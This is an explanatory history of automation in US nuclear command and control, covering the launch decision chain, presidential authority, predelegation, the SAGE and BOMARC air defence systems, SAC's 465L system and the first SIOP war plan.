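# Automated Command Systems and Political Control of Nuclear Weapons

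## How a nuclear order is made, and where machines enter

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and equipment through which a political leader learns what is happening, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and gets the order to the forces that hold them. Militaries usually call it nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that the United States has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, all supporting the President's authority over nuclear use. Computers have been part of nuclear command and control since the 1950s. They detect missiles and aircraft, help planners match weapons to targets, carry orders and take part in launching. The decision itself has stayed, formally at least, with political leaders. But a leader may want a small, staged or reversible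 response from equipment designed for a single fast, large one.

*The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Pentagon, lists five functions of a nuclear command system. The system must keep a current account of forces and weapons; detect and assess an attack and pass the warning on; send launch orders and stay in contact with the forces afterwards; find out what the strikes achieved and which forces could strike again; and go on doing all of this during and after a nuclear attack. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, Harvey (2019), a former Pentagon official for nuclear programmes, lists four: detecting and characterising the attack, holding a conference between the President and senior advisers, sending a message with the authenticated decision, and keeping control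 of the forces that survive. Unlike Harvey's list, the 1975 list has no entry for deciding how to respond, and goes directly from warning to launch orders.

### One order, from detection to launch

If missiles were launched at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of their rocket motors within minutes. Ground radars would detect the missiles in mid-flight, ten to twenty minutes after launch, giving a second reading by a different physical means. People decide whether to believe these systems before the President hears anything. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook on nuclear matters, divides the work into surveillance, correlation of sensor data with intelligence, warning, and assessment. At the warning step, operators watch automated displays and check with the sensor sites that the data are valid.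 At the assessment step, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air and missile defence command, adds a personal judgement of whether an attack on North America is in progress.

An emergency conference then brings the President together with the Secretary of Defense, the President's chief military adviser (the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs) and other senior officers. Machines supply the connection and the data for a short discussion among people. A second Congressional Research Service paper, on the authority to launch, puts the flight time of a missile from Russia at around 30 minutes and that of one fired from a submarine near the coast at perhaps half that. Some analysts conclude that the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Waiting for the radars would use up ten to twenty minutes of a 30-minute flight. The time pressure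 is greatest under launch on warning, the practice of launching missiles after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive.

What the President chooses from is mostly finished work. Strategic Command, which runs the long-range nuclear forces, prepares options in advance, an option being a strike that a leader can order as a unit. A military aide reportedly carries a book of them in the satchel known as the football. If time permits, the President can ask for something else. The options rest on calculation, and the Department of Defense handbook gives the formulas. The probability that a weapon arrives is the product of its reliability, its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch, and its chance of penetrating defences:

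PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

Multiplying this by the probability that an arriving weapon does the required damage gives the damage expectancy:

DE = PA × PD

In an invented example, a weapon that is 90 per cent reliable, 80 per cent likely to survive and 90 per cent likely to penetrate has a PA of about 0.65. If its chance of doing the required damage on arrival is 80 per cent, the damage expectancy is about 0.52. A planner whose guidance calls for 0.75 will add a second weapon, which raises the figure to 1 − (1 − 0.52)², or about 0.77, if the two succeed or fail independently. A President who opens the book years later sees the size of the option, but has little time to ask about the damage standard and the arithmetic that produced it.

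The President must then prove their identity. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes a brief exchange in which an officer at the Pentagon's command centre gives a challenge code and the President answers from a card nicknamed the biscuit. The paper distinguishes authenticating codes, which show that the person giving the order is entitled to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock missiles and warheads. The President's card provides only authentication.

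The first person to receive the President's decision might be the Secretary of Defense or, in Harvey's account, the colonel on duty at the command centre. Staff then turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains proof of legitimacy, the chosen plan, the timing and the unlocking codes. The message is too short to describe a new plan, so it can only name one that the crews already hold. Radio links, satellites and relay aircraft carry the message.

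At least two people at the receiving end check the message against sealed codes. Launching a land-based missile ordinarily takes four officers turning keys in two separate capsules, according to Lewis and Tertrais, although in some circumstances two officers in one capsule can launch up to 50 missiles. A submarine launch also involves four people. Once the crew has acted, machines carry out the rest of the launch. Commanders can use two-way radio to recall a bomber on its way to the target, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Afterwards, sensors and crews report back, and analysts estimate the damage so that the leader can decide whether to continue or stop.

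### Who may give the order

In the United States, the President alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. Harry Truman claimed that power on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when he directed that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority. NSC-30, a National Security Council policy paper, codified the rule in September 1948, according to Wellerstein's *NC3 Decision Making* (2019). Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) traces the legal basis for the power partly to the President's constitutional role as commander-in-chief and partly to statutes, one of which lets the President direct civilian agencies to hand weapons to the military.

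The president does not need the agreement of the generals or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Officers may obey only lawful orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. There has been some dispute over the Secretary of Defense's role. A Pentagon official told the Senate in 2017 that the chain of command runs through the Secretary. William Perry, a former Secretary, said that the order can go directly to commanders and that the Secretary has no authority to stop it. Wellerstein thinks statements like Perry's have largely settled the question, although the exact routes an order can take remain unclear.

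The main arguments for a single decision-maker are speed and deterrence. An enemy who knows that two people must agree may hope to kill one of them or to profit from their hesitation. Criticism of the arrangement has grown in 2026. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue from Trump's psychology in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, written during the war with Iran. Wellerstein's argument doesn't depend on who is President, which makes it harder to dismiss. He worries about a poor decision in a crisis, one that many officials would think poor but still feel bound to carry out, rather than about a President who suddenly goes mad. Several bills before Congress would restrict first use. Even their supporters accept that there would be no time for a vote with missiles already in the air, so the dispute is about a President's decision to strike first.

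Other nuclear states divide the power differently. Lewis and Tertrais, who surveyed arrangements as of early 2019, judge France and Russia closest to the American model, although Russia's defence minister and chief of the General Staff help to prepare the authorisation. In Britain only the Prime Minister can authorise use. India and Pakistan have councils under their prime ministers, China places its forces under the Central Military Commission, and North Korean law reserves the final order to the supreme leader. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries regard the more collective arrangements as less credible. This weakens the argument that a single decision-maker deters better, but not the argument that one person can decide faster.

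### Always and never

Each of these states wants its weapons to work whenever the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. The two demands conflict because safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use add obstacles, which measures to ensure that the weapons work when ordered tend to remove.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon unusable until higher authority supplies the code. It stops a rogue crew from firing, but it also stops a loyal crew if an enemy has destroyed the headquarters that holds the code. Predelegation gives commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. This lets the force retaliate after the leader is dead, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war based on their own reading of events. Navies have leaned far towards "always"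 on their submarines. According to Lewis and Tertrais, American missile submarines had no device requiring an outside code until around 1997, and the British government has held that such locks are not relevant to its own boats because so many of the crew must act together to fire.

Automation does not remove the conflict, because a faster relay helps an authentic order through and might do the same for a false one. Harvey writes that a hacker could block or alter a real launch order, or make warning systems show a launch that never happened. He thinks existing safeguards can counter such attacks, but he lists "We don't really know!" among the views he hears from specialists.

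### Three things to automate

Machines can take over information, the choice among options, or execution, and the consequences for political control are different in each case.

Automating information means letting machines detect, sort, combine and display it. The leader still decides, but relies on a picture assembled by software, and an error in that picture can mislead even a leader who retains full formal authority. Automating the choice means letting a machine rank the options, recommend one or, in the extreme case, select it. Even a ranking matters when the leader has under ten minutes. Automating execution means that once someone has given the order, machines relay it, check codes, time the launches and fire. This makes it more certain that the order will be carried out, and it may leave fewer moments at which a person can stop or change what is happening.

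Current interest in artificial intelligence is mainly in warning and decision support. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect these to be its main uses, with updating target lists a secondary one. They report that General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, called AI central to modernising the system but insisted that human judgement would remain final. They also think it highly likely that integration has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. That work is thin evidence, because research and risk testing at a laboratory are quite different from use in a warning centre.

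The usual terms for human control come from a 2012 Pentagon definition, which the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot engage a target until a person has selected it and authorised the attack. A human is *on the loop* when the system can act without that input but a supervisor can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system selects and attacks targets without any human involvement. Several nuclear states have since pledged to keep a human in the loop. However, the definition covers only selection and authorisation, so a President who acts on a machine-made warning and picks from a machine-ranked list still satisfies it.

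### Why a small strike is harder to command

A small strike usually needs a larger command system than an all-out one. An all-out strike needs only one message, which will already have gone out if the headquarters is destroyed a minute later. A graded response lets a leader set the size, targets and timing in steps, so the command system must still work after the first step.

Harvey compares the Cold War decision to a "multiple choice test" and a modern one to an "essay test". He lists four things a President would want to know in a massive surprise attack, the last being which of four retaliatory options the advisers recommend. For a limited exchange he lists sixteen, including whether the attack was an accident, how the conventional war is going, how many innocent people a nuclear reply would kill, what the attacker is saying, and how the advisers know that their information is accurate.

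Answering them requires current knowledge, beginning with the state of one's own forces, since a leader who wants to use six missiles has to know which missiles remain. It also requires more distinct orders. Somebody has to prepare a separate plan for each option and each withhold (an instruction to leave a country, a class of targets or part of the force out of a strike), and crews and equipment must be able to tell each one from the others. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, quotes the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby as saying that the department is "increasing" the options available to the President.

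Two-way communication also has to survive. The Cold War system needed only modest bandwidth for its orders, but consulting allies, and perhaps the enemy, requires good voice, video and data links. Harvey fears that these links would start failing before the first nuclear explosion, because the satellites that carry nuclear orders also serve conventional forces and would be tempting targets in a conventional war. Nuclear command does depend on shared satellites, but Harvey is arguing for a costly modernisation, and his scenarios suit that argument.

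The last requirement is time to think. A President can choose to wait because submarines can survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases early. The Congressional Research Service points out that even during the Cold War, a President could have delayed instead of ordering a massive launch within 30 minutes. Some analysts reply that the command system nevertheless developed around launch under attack. In 2013 Barack Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in planning while keeping the option available.

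Whether a leader really had a choice therefore depends on the equipment in use at the time, and cannot be determined from formal authority alone. Four more specific questions are more useful. What did the machine determine, either through earlier calculations or through its operation at the time? Could the political leader vary the size, targets or timing of the strike, or only decide whether it happened? How late could someone still change the decision or stop it? What went wrong in tests, exercises or service?

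## The SAGE air defence computers and nuclear interceptors

The first computers in American nuclear command directed air defence. In the early 1950s planners feared that a nuclear war would open with a mass raid by Soviet bombers. To stop one, the defenders had to match reports from many radars to individual aircraft, then send fighters to where each bomber would be minutes later. They did this poorly in exercises. NORAD's *Historical Summary July 1956*, a declassified command history of the year to June 1957, describes a test in which 120 Navy aircraft approached the West Coast at heights between 40 feet and 42,000 feet. The defenders detected 30 and intercepted 13. A year later, against 42 carrier aircraft, they detected 12 on the way in and intercepted none of those. The command's historians blamed radars that missed very low and very high aircraft, a problem no computer could fix. But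 computers were well suited to sorting the reports and calculating the interceptions, because the same calculation recurred hundreds of times and the next radar sweep showed whether the answer had been right.

The Air Force's solution was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, designed mainly at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Earnest (1989), who worked on SAGE from 1956 to 1960, describes it in *SAGE-BOMARC risks* as the first large real-time computer system. Each regional headquarters, or direction centre, had two AN/FSQ-7 computers, one running and one on standby. *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a history dissertation (Volmar, 2019), gives the size of each computer as 21,000 square feet. The main memory held about 256 kilobytes.

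### From radar echo to interception

Radar sites converted their echoes into digital data and sent the data over land lines to the direction centre. The computer there matched each new report to earlier ones and tracked every aircraft's position, course and speed. People intervened in these two steps only when something went wrong.

The computer only helped with the next step, identification. Staff compared tracks with filed flight plans, and a commander decided whether to declare an aircraft hostile. On the early warning line across the Arctic, the 1957 procedure allowed an aircraft to be an hour or 100 nautical miles off its plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a better system that would recognise at least 95 per cent of friendly traffic as friendly.

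An operator at one of about 50 display consoles then chose the weapon. Earnest recalls that the operators used a light gun with a pistol grip and trigger, and assigned an interceptor to a bomber by "shooting" the bomber's symbol on the screen. After that the computer took over again and worked out where the two aircraft could meet. In an invented example, a bomber 120 miles north of an airfield flies due east at 9 miles a minute, and an interceptor from the airfield flies at 15. They can meet after t minutes if

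(15t)² = 120² + (9t)²

which gives t = 10. The interceptor has to head for a point 90 miles east and 120 miles north, where there is nothing yet. If the bomber's real speed is 10 miles a minute, it will be ten miles beyond that point when the interceptor arrives, so the computer had to keep correcting the course from fresh radar data. It sent the corrections to the aircraft by radio data link.

Corrections came more slowly when there were many aircraft in the sky. In *Stories about SAGE*, a collection of veterans' recollections kept by Ed Thelen, Chris McWilliams remembers that the computer took longer to run through its whole program as the load grew. When a run took 15 seconds, the crew began to discard data. The bomber in the example covers more than two miles in that time.

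"Semi-automatic" therefore meant that the computer tracked aircraft and steered weapons, while people identified targets and assigned weapons to them. SAGE kept a human in the loop by the Pentagon's 2012 definition, but that human was a duty officer, and the political leader had no SAGE console.

The BOMARC missile was an unmanned interceptor that Boeing built for the Air Force, and it could carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. When a launch command arrived from SAGE by land line, the shelter roof rolled back and the missile rose upright. It launched only if it had also received a complete set of initial guidance commands. A rocket lifted it, a ramjet carried it towards the bomber, and near the target its own radar guided its final dive.

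### Why the warheads were nuclear

Interest in nuclear warheads began before SAGE was ready. According to the Directorate of Historical Services' *Nuclear Weapons in the Air Defense System*, the Air Defense Command formally requested an interceptor weapon in January 1952 with a kill probability close to 100 per cent, even against a bomber that was evading or jamming. The command also hoped to destroy the enemy's bomb along with the aircraft.

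Nuclear warheads allowed interceptors to be less accurate. Time magazine reported that one air defence warhead could make two to five cubic miles of air deadly to a bomber. A sphere of that volume has a radius of about a mile, so an interceptor could miss by most of a mile and still succeed. The Genie, an air-to-air rocket with a nuclear warhead, entered service on 1 January 1957. That July the Air Force exploded one at 18,000 feet above five volunteer officers, partly to publicise the weapon.

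By 1961 air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal, according to the historian Christopher Bright, whose documents appear in the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). The count includes the Army's ground-launched Nike-Hercules missile as well as the weapons that SAGE guided.

### Permission in advance

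Until 1956 any use of a nuclear weapon needed the President's explicit permission. In early 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of MIT, told Eisenhower's National Security Council that air defence could not wait for that permission. In the invented example above, the bomber would have flown another 90 miles during a ten-minute telephone call to Washington. The panel wanted the defenders to attack bombers as soon as the warning system identified them, while they were still far from their targets, and asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

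Some evidence suggested that Washington would be slow. The Department of Defense (1956) told Eisenhower that a practice alert in June 1955 had shown a risk of serious delay in transferring weapons from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military, even with every official at work and undisturbed. This delay concerned custody of the weapons rather than permission to fire them, but both depended on reaching senior people quickly.

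Eisenhower approved the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense" on 18 April 1956. Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, summarised it in 1958 in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. It allowed the use of nuclear weapons, under specified conditions, to defend against air attack in the United States and its territories and in the coastal identification zones. Censors have removed a third entry from his list. The Joint Chiefs' later instructions, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, date the authorisation to 19 April. A chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates Eisenhower's approval of instructions for the air defence forces to late 1956, but it may refer to orders that put the April document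 into effect.

The practical conditions are easier to see in the engagement rules of 13 May 1957, issued by NORAD's predecessor, the Continental Air Defense Command (CONAD). An aircraft that committed a hostile act and endangered the country was hostile. Commanders down to the level of an air division, one of the regional commands, could also declare an aircraft hostile if it had no proper flight clearance, presented "a clear and present danger" and met one of five further tests:

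- it carried the markings of a known enemy;
- it was in a coastal zone on a course for the United States;
- it failed identification after a warning that attack was probable or imminent;
- it appeared to belong to an attack already under way;
- intelligence indicated that it was on its way to attack.

The third test is the troubling one because the identification system might fail to recognise many friendly aircraft. Canada's rules were stricter. Outside a declared emergency, only the head of its air defence command or his deputy could order an attack on an aircraft that had not yet done anything hostile.

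General Earle Partridge, who commanded CONAD, disclosed the arrangement in September 1957, when he told *U.S. News and World Report* that the President had approved the use of any weapon at his disposal "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". He said nobody would have to wire Washington first, although his staff would probably be on the telephone when the weapon went off. Few people noticed until the *New York Times* repeated the story a year later. The Pentagon then tightened its rules on what officers could say.

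In May 1957 Eisenhower extended advance permission beyond air defence to cover attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and, in some circumstances, the response to a nuclear attack on the United States. Detailed instructions to senior commanders followed in 1959. Lay saw a problem with the 1958 draft, which allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons against all parts of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet territory. With long-range weapons, that might amount to retaliation. Air defence had been the easier case because the weapons were small and would explode over the country they were defending, against aircraft that had already flown most of the way there.

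In 1959 Christian Herter and the Secretary of Defense applied the same thinking to an ally. In *Request for Authority to Provide Atomic Weapons for U.K. Air Defense Forces*, they proposed letting British fighters carry the Genie because the fighters might have to fire before the President could answer. They suggested that an American commander confirm Britain was on a high state of alert before the fighters took off with the weapons, and that an American confirm the target was hostile before anyone fired.

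### What a leader could still change

Eisenhower kept tight control of the weapons in peacetime. In July 1958 he halted a test of the Genie and the Nike-Hercules over the Gulf of Mexico, a week before it was due, after his Secretary of State reported on talks with Cuba and Mexico. In war his influence would have come almost entirely from rules he had approved years before. He could have withdrawn the authorisation, but he was never meant to decide on individual targets.

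Officers nearer the battle had more chances to stop an engagement. Under the 1957 rules, an engagement could begin with visual signals, radio calls and warning bursts before moving to destruction. A fighter pilot could therefore take a last look at the target, which was not possible with a BOMARC. For ground-based weapons, a division commander could order "Hold Fire" and could authorise his senior directors to do the same. If the commander did not immediately confirm a director's order, the missile units were automatically released from it. A complete breakdown in communications left the local antiaircraft commander to decide when to fire, which favoured the "always" side of the always/never dilemma.

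During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a shortage of conventional warheads limited how far air defence units could avoid using nuclear weapons. Senior defence officials wanted any Soviet bombers flying from Cuba met with conventional weapons. General John Gerhart, the commander of NORAD, objected. He wanted weapons with the greatest possible killing power, and he reminded the Joint Chiefs that he already had authority to use nuclear ones. He also pointed out that in most places the Nike-Hercules units had no high-explosive warheads. The Joint Chiefs held to conventional weapons around Florida unless events elsewhere pointed to a general attack. An officer in their war room then asked about Gerhart's warhead claim and learned that it was mostly right: 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The battalion on its way to Florida could obey the order because all 72 of its missiles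 carried conventional warheads, but a conventional-only order across most of the country would have left the missile batteries with almost nothing to fire.

### Two faults in the BOMARC launch system

Earnest's group was assigned to connect BOMARC to SAGE, and it found two defects while reviewing the launch commands. He published his account about thirty years later, in 1989, on an internet forum about computer risks.

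The first was in a test feature that Boeing's engineers had included, which sent the missile imitation launch commands to check its electronics while suppressing the launch itself. The review found that a tested missile stayed ready to launch. If someone returned the system to normal operation without resetting each missile, all the tested missiles would rise and launch at once. Boeing changed the design soon after learning of the problem.

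The second problem came from a precaution against line failure. Two land lines ran to each missile site by different routes, and if the first failed, the equipment switched to the other. If both failed, the equipment stayed connected to a dead line, amplified the noise and treated it as a stream of random digits. Earnest's group calculated that such a stream would take, on average, a little over two minutes to produce something that looked like a command to fire.

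A fire command alone would raise the missile but not launch it, since a full set of guidance commands also had to arrive within a short period. In a stream of random binary digits, the average wait for a particular sequence roughly doubles with each digit added. A short command can therefore appear by chance within minutes, while a long set of acceptable commands is extremely improbable. The guidance requirement existed mainly to direct the missile, but it also protected the site. The engineers concluded that the fault posed no nuclear danger.

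Earnest writes that a couple of weeks after he reported the problem, both lines failed at a site in Maryland and a missile rose, began its launch sequence and aborted. He then chaired the committee that fixed the problem by making the equipment disconnect when both lines were bad. The five BOMARC sites that the Joint Chiefs had approved by February 1957 were in New Jersey, New York, Massachusetts and Maine, so either a later site was involved or Earnest misremembered the state. His engineering account is specific and internally consistent, but it is one participant's memory, and he tells it as an entertaining story.

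He also had to satisfy a government board that the daily chance of an accidental launch was below a very small number, and that "one berserk person" could not launch a missile alone. Similar questions later arose over the Minuteman missile. Such calculations did not cover every accident. On 7 June 1960, four days after a BOMARC site in New Jersey passed a nuclear safety inspection, a burst of pressurised helium started a fire that engulfed a missile in its shelter. Checks outside the base found no radiation.

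### A pattern for other command systems

During the late 1950s the Air Force began nearly two dozen computerised command and control systems, and Volmar argues that most of them descended in some way from SAGE. He explains this with the "garbage-can" model from organisational sociology, in which solutions and problems arise separately and are sometimes matched. On this view the Air Force already had an impressive computer, and many of its offices had problems to which a similar machine could be applied, rather than the Air Force studying what nuclear command required and then choosing a computer. Each system looked sensible to the organisation that used it, but together they did not provide a defence against thermonuclear war. Volmar adds that the programmes let the government act while turning awkward questions of political organisation into technology projects.

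Earnest recalls that visiting generals and members of Congress saw dim rooms full of glowing displays and admired the image of central control. Curtis LeMay's Strategic Air Command then wanted a system at least as fancy, although Earnest thought it would have little to do. He says the specifications for the new systems generally contained no measurable standard of performance. He also says his group studied the F-109, a proposed fighter that could find bombers with its own radar, and concluded that it could keep fighting after SAGE was gone. The Air Force had a colonel write a refutation and insisted that anyone who asked for the study receive both.

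The copying began before anyone had shown that SAGE could stop a bomber attack. In late 1956 and early 1957, Strategic Air Command bombers jammed the radars of the existing air defence system so thoroughly that one regional commander said his people could not read through the jamming at all. Earnest thought that an attacker would do the same to SAGE and that its tracking programs would then fail. MIT had wanted the centres underground and away from likely targets, but the Pentagon put them in surface buildings to save money, many of them on bomber bases that the Soviet Union would attack anyway. Later exercises did little to settle how well the defences would work. Gary Odle, a SAGE controller in the 1970s, remembers attackers flying high and slow through the best radar coverage, and a kill rate of about 99 per cent. Joe Romito, who served with Nike missiles from 1968 to 1970, remembers heavy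 jamming and units that stopped a third of the attackers at best.

A design that suited air defence may not suit a President. SAGE handled many similar decisions with one agreed aim, to destroy the bomber. If the computer sent a fighter to the wrong place, the next radar report showed the error and an operator could assign another. A President deciding on a nuclear strike may choose only once, and gets feedback only after the missiles have been launched. The President must also decide the aim of the strike, so there is no agreed aim to give a programmer. SAGE did not have to deal with questions like those in Harvey's "essay test".

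Even so, the decision to use nuclear weapons would be made just once only in an all-out war. A graded response depends on current information, and SAGE was best at collecting and displaying it. Strategic Air Command also had continuous work that a computer could help with, since it had hundreds of bombers to track. SAGE's design was a reasonable model for gathering information but a poor one for making the decision. It was a worse model for surviving an attack, because an air battle might be over before the loss of its headquarters mattered, while a graded response cannot be run without a headquarters.

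This supports part of Volmar's thesis. But a poor fit does not prove that nobody thought about the fit, and SAGE itself is hard to explain with the garbage-can model because it began with a real threat and a real shortage of computing. The model works better for SAGE's descendants, where Earnest describes a machine for which a task still had to be found.

### Missiles overtake the bomber defences

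Neither SAGE's fighters nor its BOMARC missiles could stop a ballistic missile's warhead falling from space, and its concrete centres were easy targets for one. In March 1957, the year before SAGE's deployment began, CONAD had already told the Joint Chiefs that a defence against intercontinental missiles was its "most urgent future" requirement.

The Soviet Union invested in missiles instead of long-range bombers because bombers were expensive and it lacked bases near the United States. Volmar traces the effect on SAGE's construction schedule. The plan of December 1955 called for 46 direction centres by 1961, at a cost of $1.161 billion. By late 1957 the plan was for 28, with eight higher-level combat centres. In 1958 the Air Force began cutting sites to pay for new centres deep underground, then suspended that programme in 1959, when digging was under way at only one, in North Bay, Ontario.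 It completed 22 direction centres. By the time North Bay opened in 1963, still using vacuum tubes, five other centres had already closed, each after four years or less of operation. SAGE cost $2 billion a year in 1962, when the Secretary of Defense decided to scale it down.

A reduced SAGE network operated until 1983, and the last nuclear air defence weapons remained in service until 1986. But from about 1960 the most important warning was of missiles, which the air defences could not shoot down. The remaining decision was whether to strike back. The forces for that belonged to Strategic Air Command, which was already building its own computerised control system, 465L.

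## The Strategic Air Command control system and the first single war plan

Strategic Air Command (SAC) flew the country's long-range bombers and, from September 1959, also held its first intercontinental missiles. Two projects at SAC's headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, shaped what a President could do with these forces. The 465L computer system, which took most of a decade to arrive, was meant to collect reports from SAC's bases and send orders back. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the general nuclear war plan from 1960 until 2003, determined what those orders could contain. Planners finished the first version in about four months.

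### A control centre running behind its bombers

SAC had aircraft at bases on several continents and had to know which were ready, which were in the air and which were out of action. By 1954 its commander doubted that the control centre could keep up with the reports. In May 1957 the staff began running an IBM 704 computer alongside the manual system in SAC's underground headquarters. The trial proved that a computer could do the work, according to Wainstein and colleagues, but combining it with manual methods of sending and posting data caused serious trouble. The control centre was on average an hour and a half behind the force, long enough for a bomber flying at 500 miles an hour to cover 750 miles, and SAC's commander dismissed such information as "historical data". In extreme cases the delay was six hours.

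Orders travelled through SAC faster than reports did. A controller in Omaha could pick up one handset and speak through a loudspeaker in the control room of every SAC base in the United States. Alert bombers had 15 minutes to take off, and SAC wanted the warning to take no more than a minute and a half of that. In mid-1958, daily tests of the alerting telephones still revealed many faults.

Three months after installing the IBM machine, SAC asked for a larger system, which became 465L. It was to have computers at Omaha and at the headquarters of the subordinate air forces, a secure network connecting them, and displays for commanders. It would automate the handling of information and the relay of orders. People would still choose among strikes, either directly or through a plan they had already prepared.

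The Air Force wanted a first working version by January 1960 and the complete system by January 1962. The main contractor, International Telephone and Telegraph, raised its estimate from $107 million to $137.8 million within months. The estimate rose to $339.7 million by October 1959, and in 1960 it reached $387.6 million even after SAC had given up some of the equipment. Wainstein and colleagues attribute the increases to the Pentagon's limits on funding, subcontractors' prices, growing complexity and SAC's failure to specify its operational needs at the start. That failure fits Earnest's complaint that the systems modelled on SAGE had no measurable standard of performance.

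Pentagon officials had a more basic objection. If a war began with a Soviet missile attack, the attack would destroy 465L before anyone could use it. SAC answered that peacetime training and exercises alone would justify the system's cost, but this did not persuade the officials.

The Winter Study Group, a panel of Air Force and civilian consultants, took up the problem in 1960. It pointed out that the right command system depended on whether the United States planned to retaliate as soon as it had warning or to survive the attack and then respond deliberately. The panel thought relying on a quick response was too risky, because the warning might fail or be false. It feared that the planned systems would be too unreliable for a quick response and too fragile for a deliberate one, and it preferred to spend money on survival rather than elaborate electronics.

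The Air Force sought money to harden the four main control centres, but hardening them made little sense while the lines between them stayed exposed. In July 1961 the Department of Defense limited 465L to use before an attack. A separate system, built around flying command posts, would control the force afterwards. SAC had kept an aircraft in the air continuously for this purpose since 3 February 1961, with a general on board who could relay the order to attack and, if he lost contact with every SAC headquarters, take over as commander. In 1961 the aircraft could do little more than alert the force and direct its launch.

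The decision made sense as engineering, but it poorly served a President who wanted a graded response. 465L would give a good account of American forces up to the first exchange, but it would probably not survive to show what remained when a leader most needed to know, while deciding whether to continue. Even the limited version was not working until more than six years after SAC's request, and the complete system was more than three years late, arriving in 1965 at the earliest.

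### Why the services needed a common timetable

Coordination had been easy while the United States had few atomic weapons and hardly anyone outside the Air Force could deliver them. A paper that the Joint Chiefs of Staff circulated in August 1959 dates the change to 1952, when the stockpile was growing and other forces were gaining the means to use it. By March 1960 the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific planned to strike about half of the scheduled targets, and SAC planned to strike the rest.

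The commanders compared target lists at yearly conferences and set up coordination centres in England and Hawaii, but each exercise between 1958 and 1960 still produced more than 200 time-over-target conflicts, in which strikes by different forces would interfere with one another. At worst, a crew could reach its target just as another command's bomb exploded there. General Nathan Twining, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, concluded that attacks should be "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible", with little reliance on communications once the war had begun. By "automatic" he meant that crews would follow a timetable, not that a machine would give the order.

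Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, fought the proposal because he expected SAC to use it to gain control of the Navy's new Polaris missile submarines. Eisenhower heard him out for two hours on 11 August 1960, then decided in favour of a common plan. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, became director of a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff at his own headquarters. The Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs approved the staff's first plan on 2 December. The plan, called SIOP-62 after fiscal year 1962, took effect in April 1961.

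### From 80,000 targets to 1,060 aim points

The planners reduced a catalogue of more than 80,000 possible targets to 3,729 installations. Many were so close together that one weapon could destroy several. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for Kennedy, says that 1,060 aim points covered the whole list. About 800 of them were military.

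The planners then assigned weapons to each aim point, beginning with the missiles, which would arrive first, and kept adding weapons until the chance that at least one would arrive was high enough. As in the damage expectancy calculation, each added weapon multiplies the remaining chance of failure by the same fraction. If each has a 60 per cent chance of arriving (an invented figure), two weapons give 84 per cent, three about 94 and four about 97. Eisenhower had approved a minimum of 75 per cent, which two such weapons would meet, but the planners went higher. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) gives an average of 85 per cent for SIOP-62, and *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) cites a message in which Burke complained of 97 per cent for 202 of the aim points.

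Requiring a high probability of damage had the same effect. When Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, visited Omaha in February 1961, the Pentagon's research director, Herbert York, told him that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the force needed, and that raising it to 99 would double it. These figures follow because the number of weapons needed is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted chance of failure, and the logarithms of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01 are in the ratio 0.52 to 1 to 2. McNamara also asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and was told three of 80 kilotons each, compared with 22 kilotons for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

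These standards counted only blast damage, not fire or radiation. They also treated a weapon that missed its target as having done nothing, although Burke pointed out that misses "will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". McNamara thought that if the planners sent four weapons to make sure one arrived, several probably would, and the fallout could be "fantastic".

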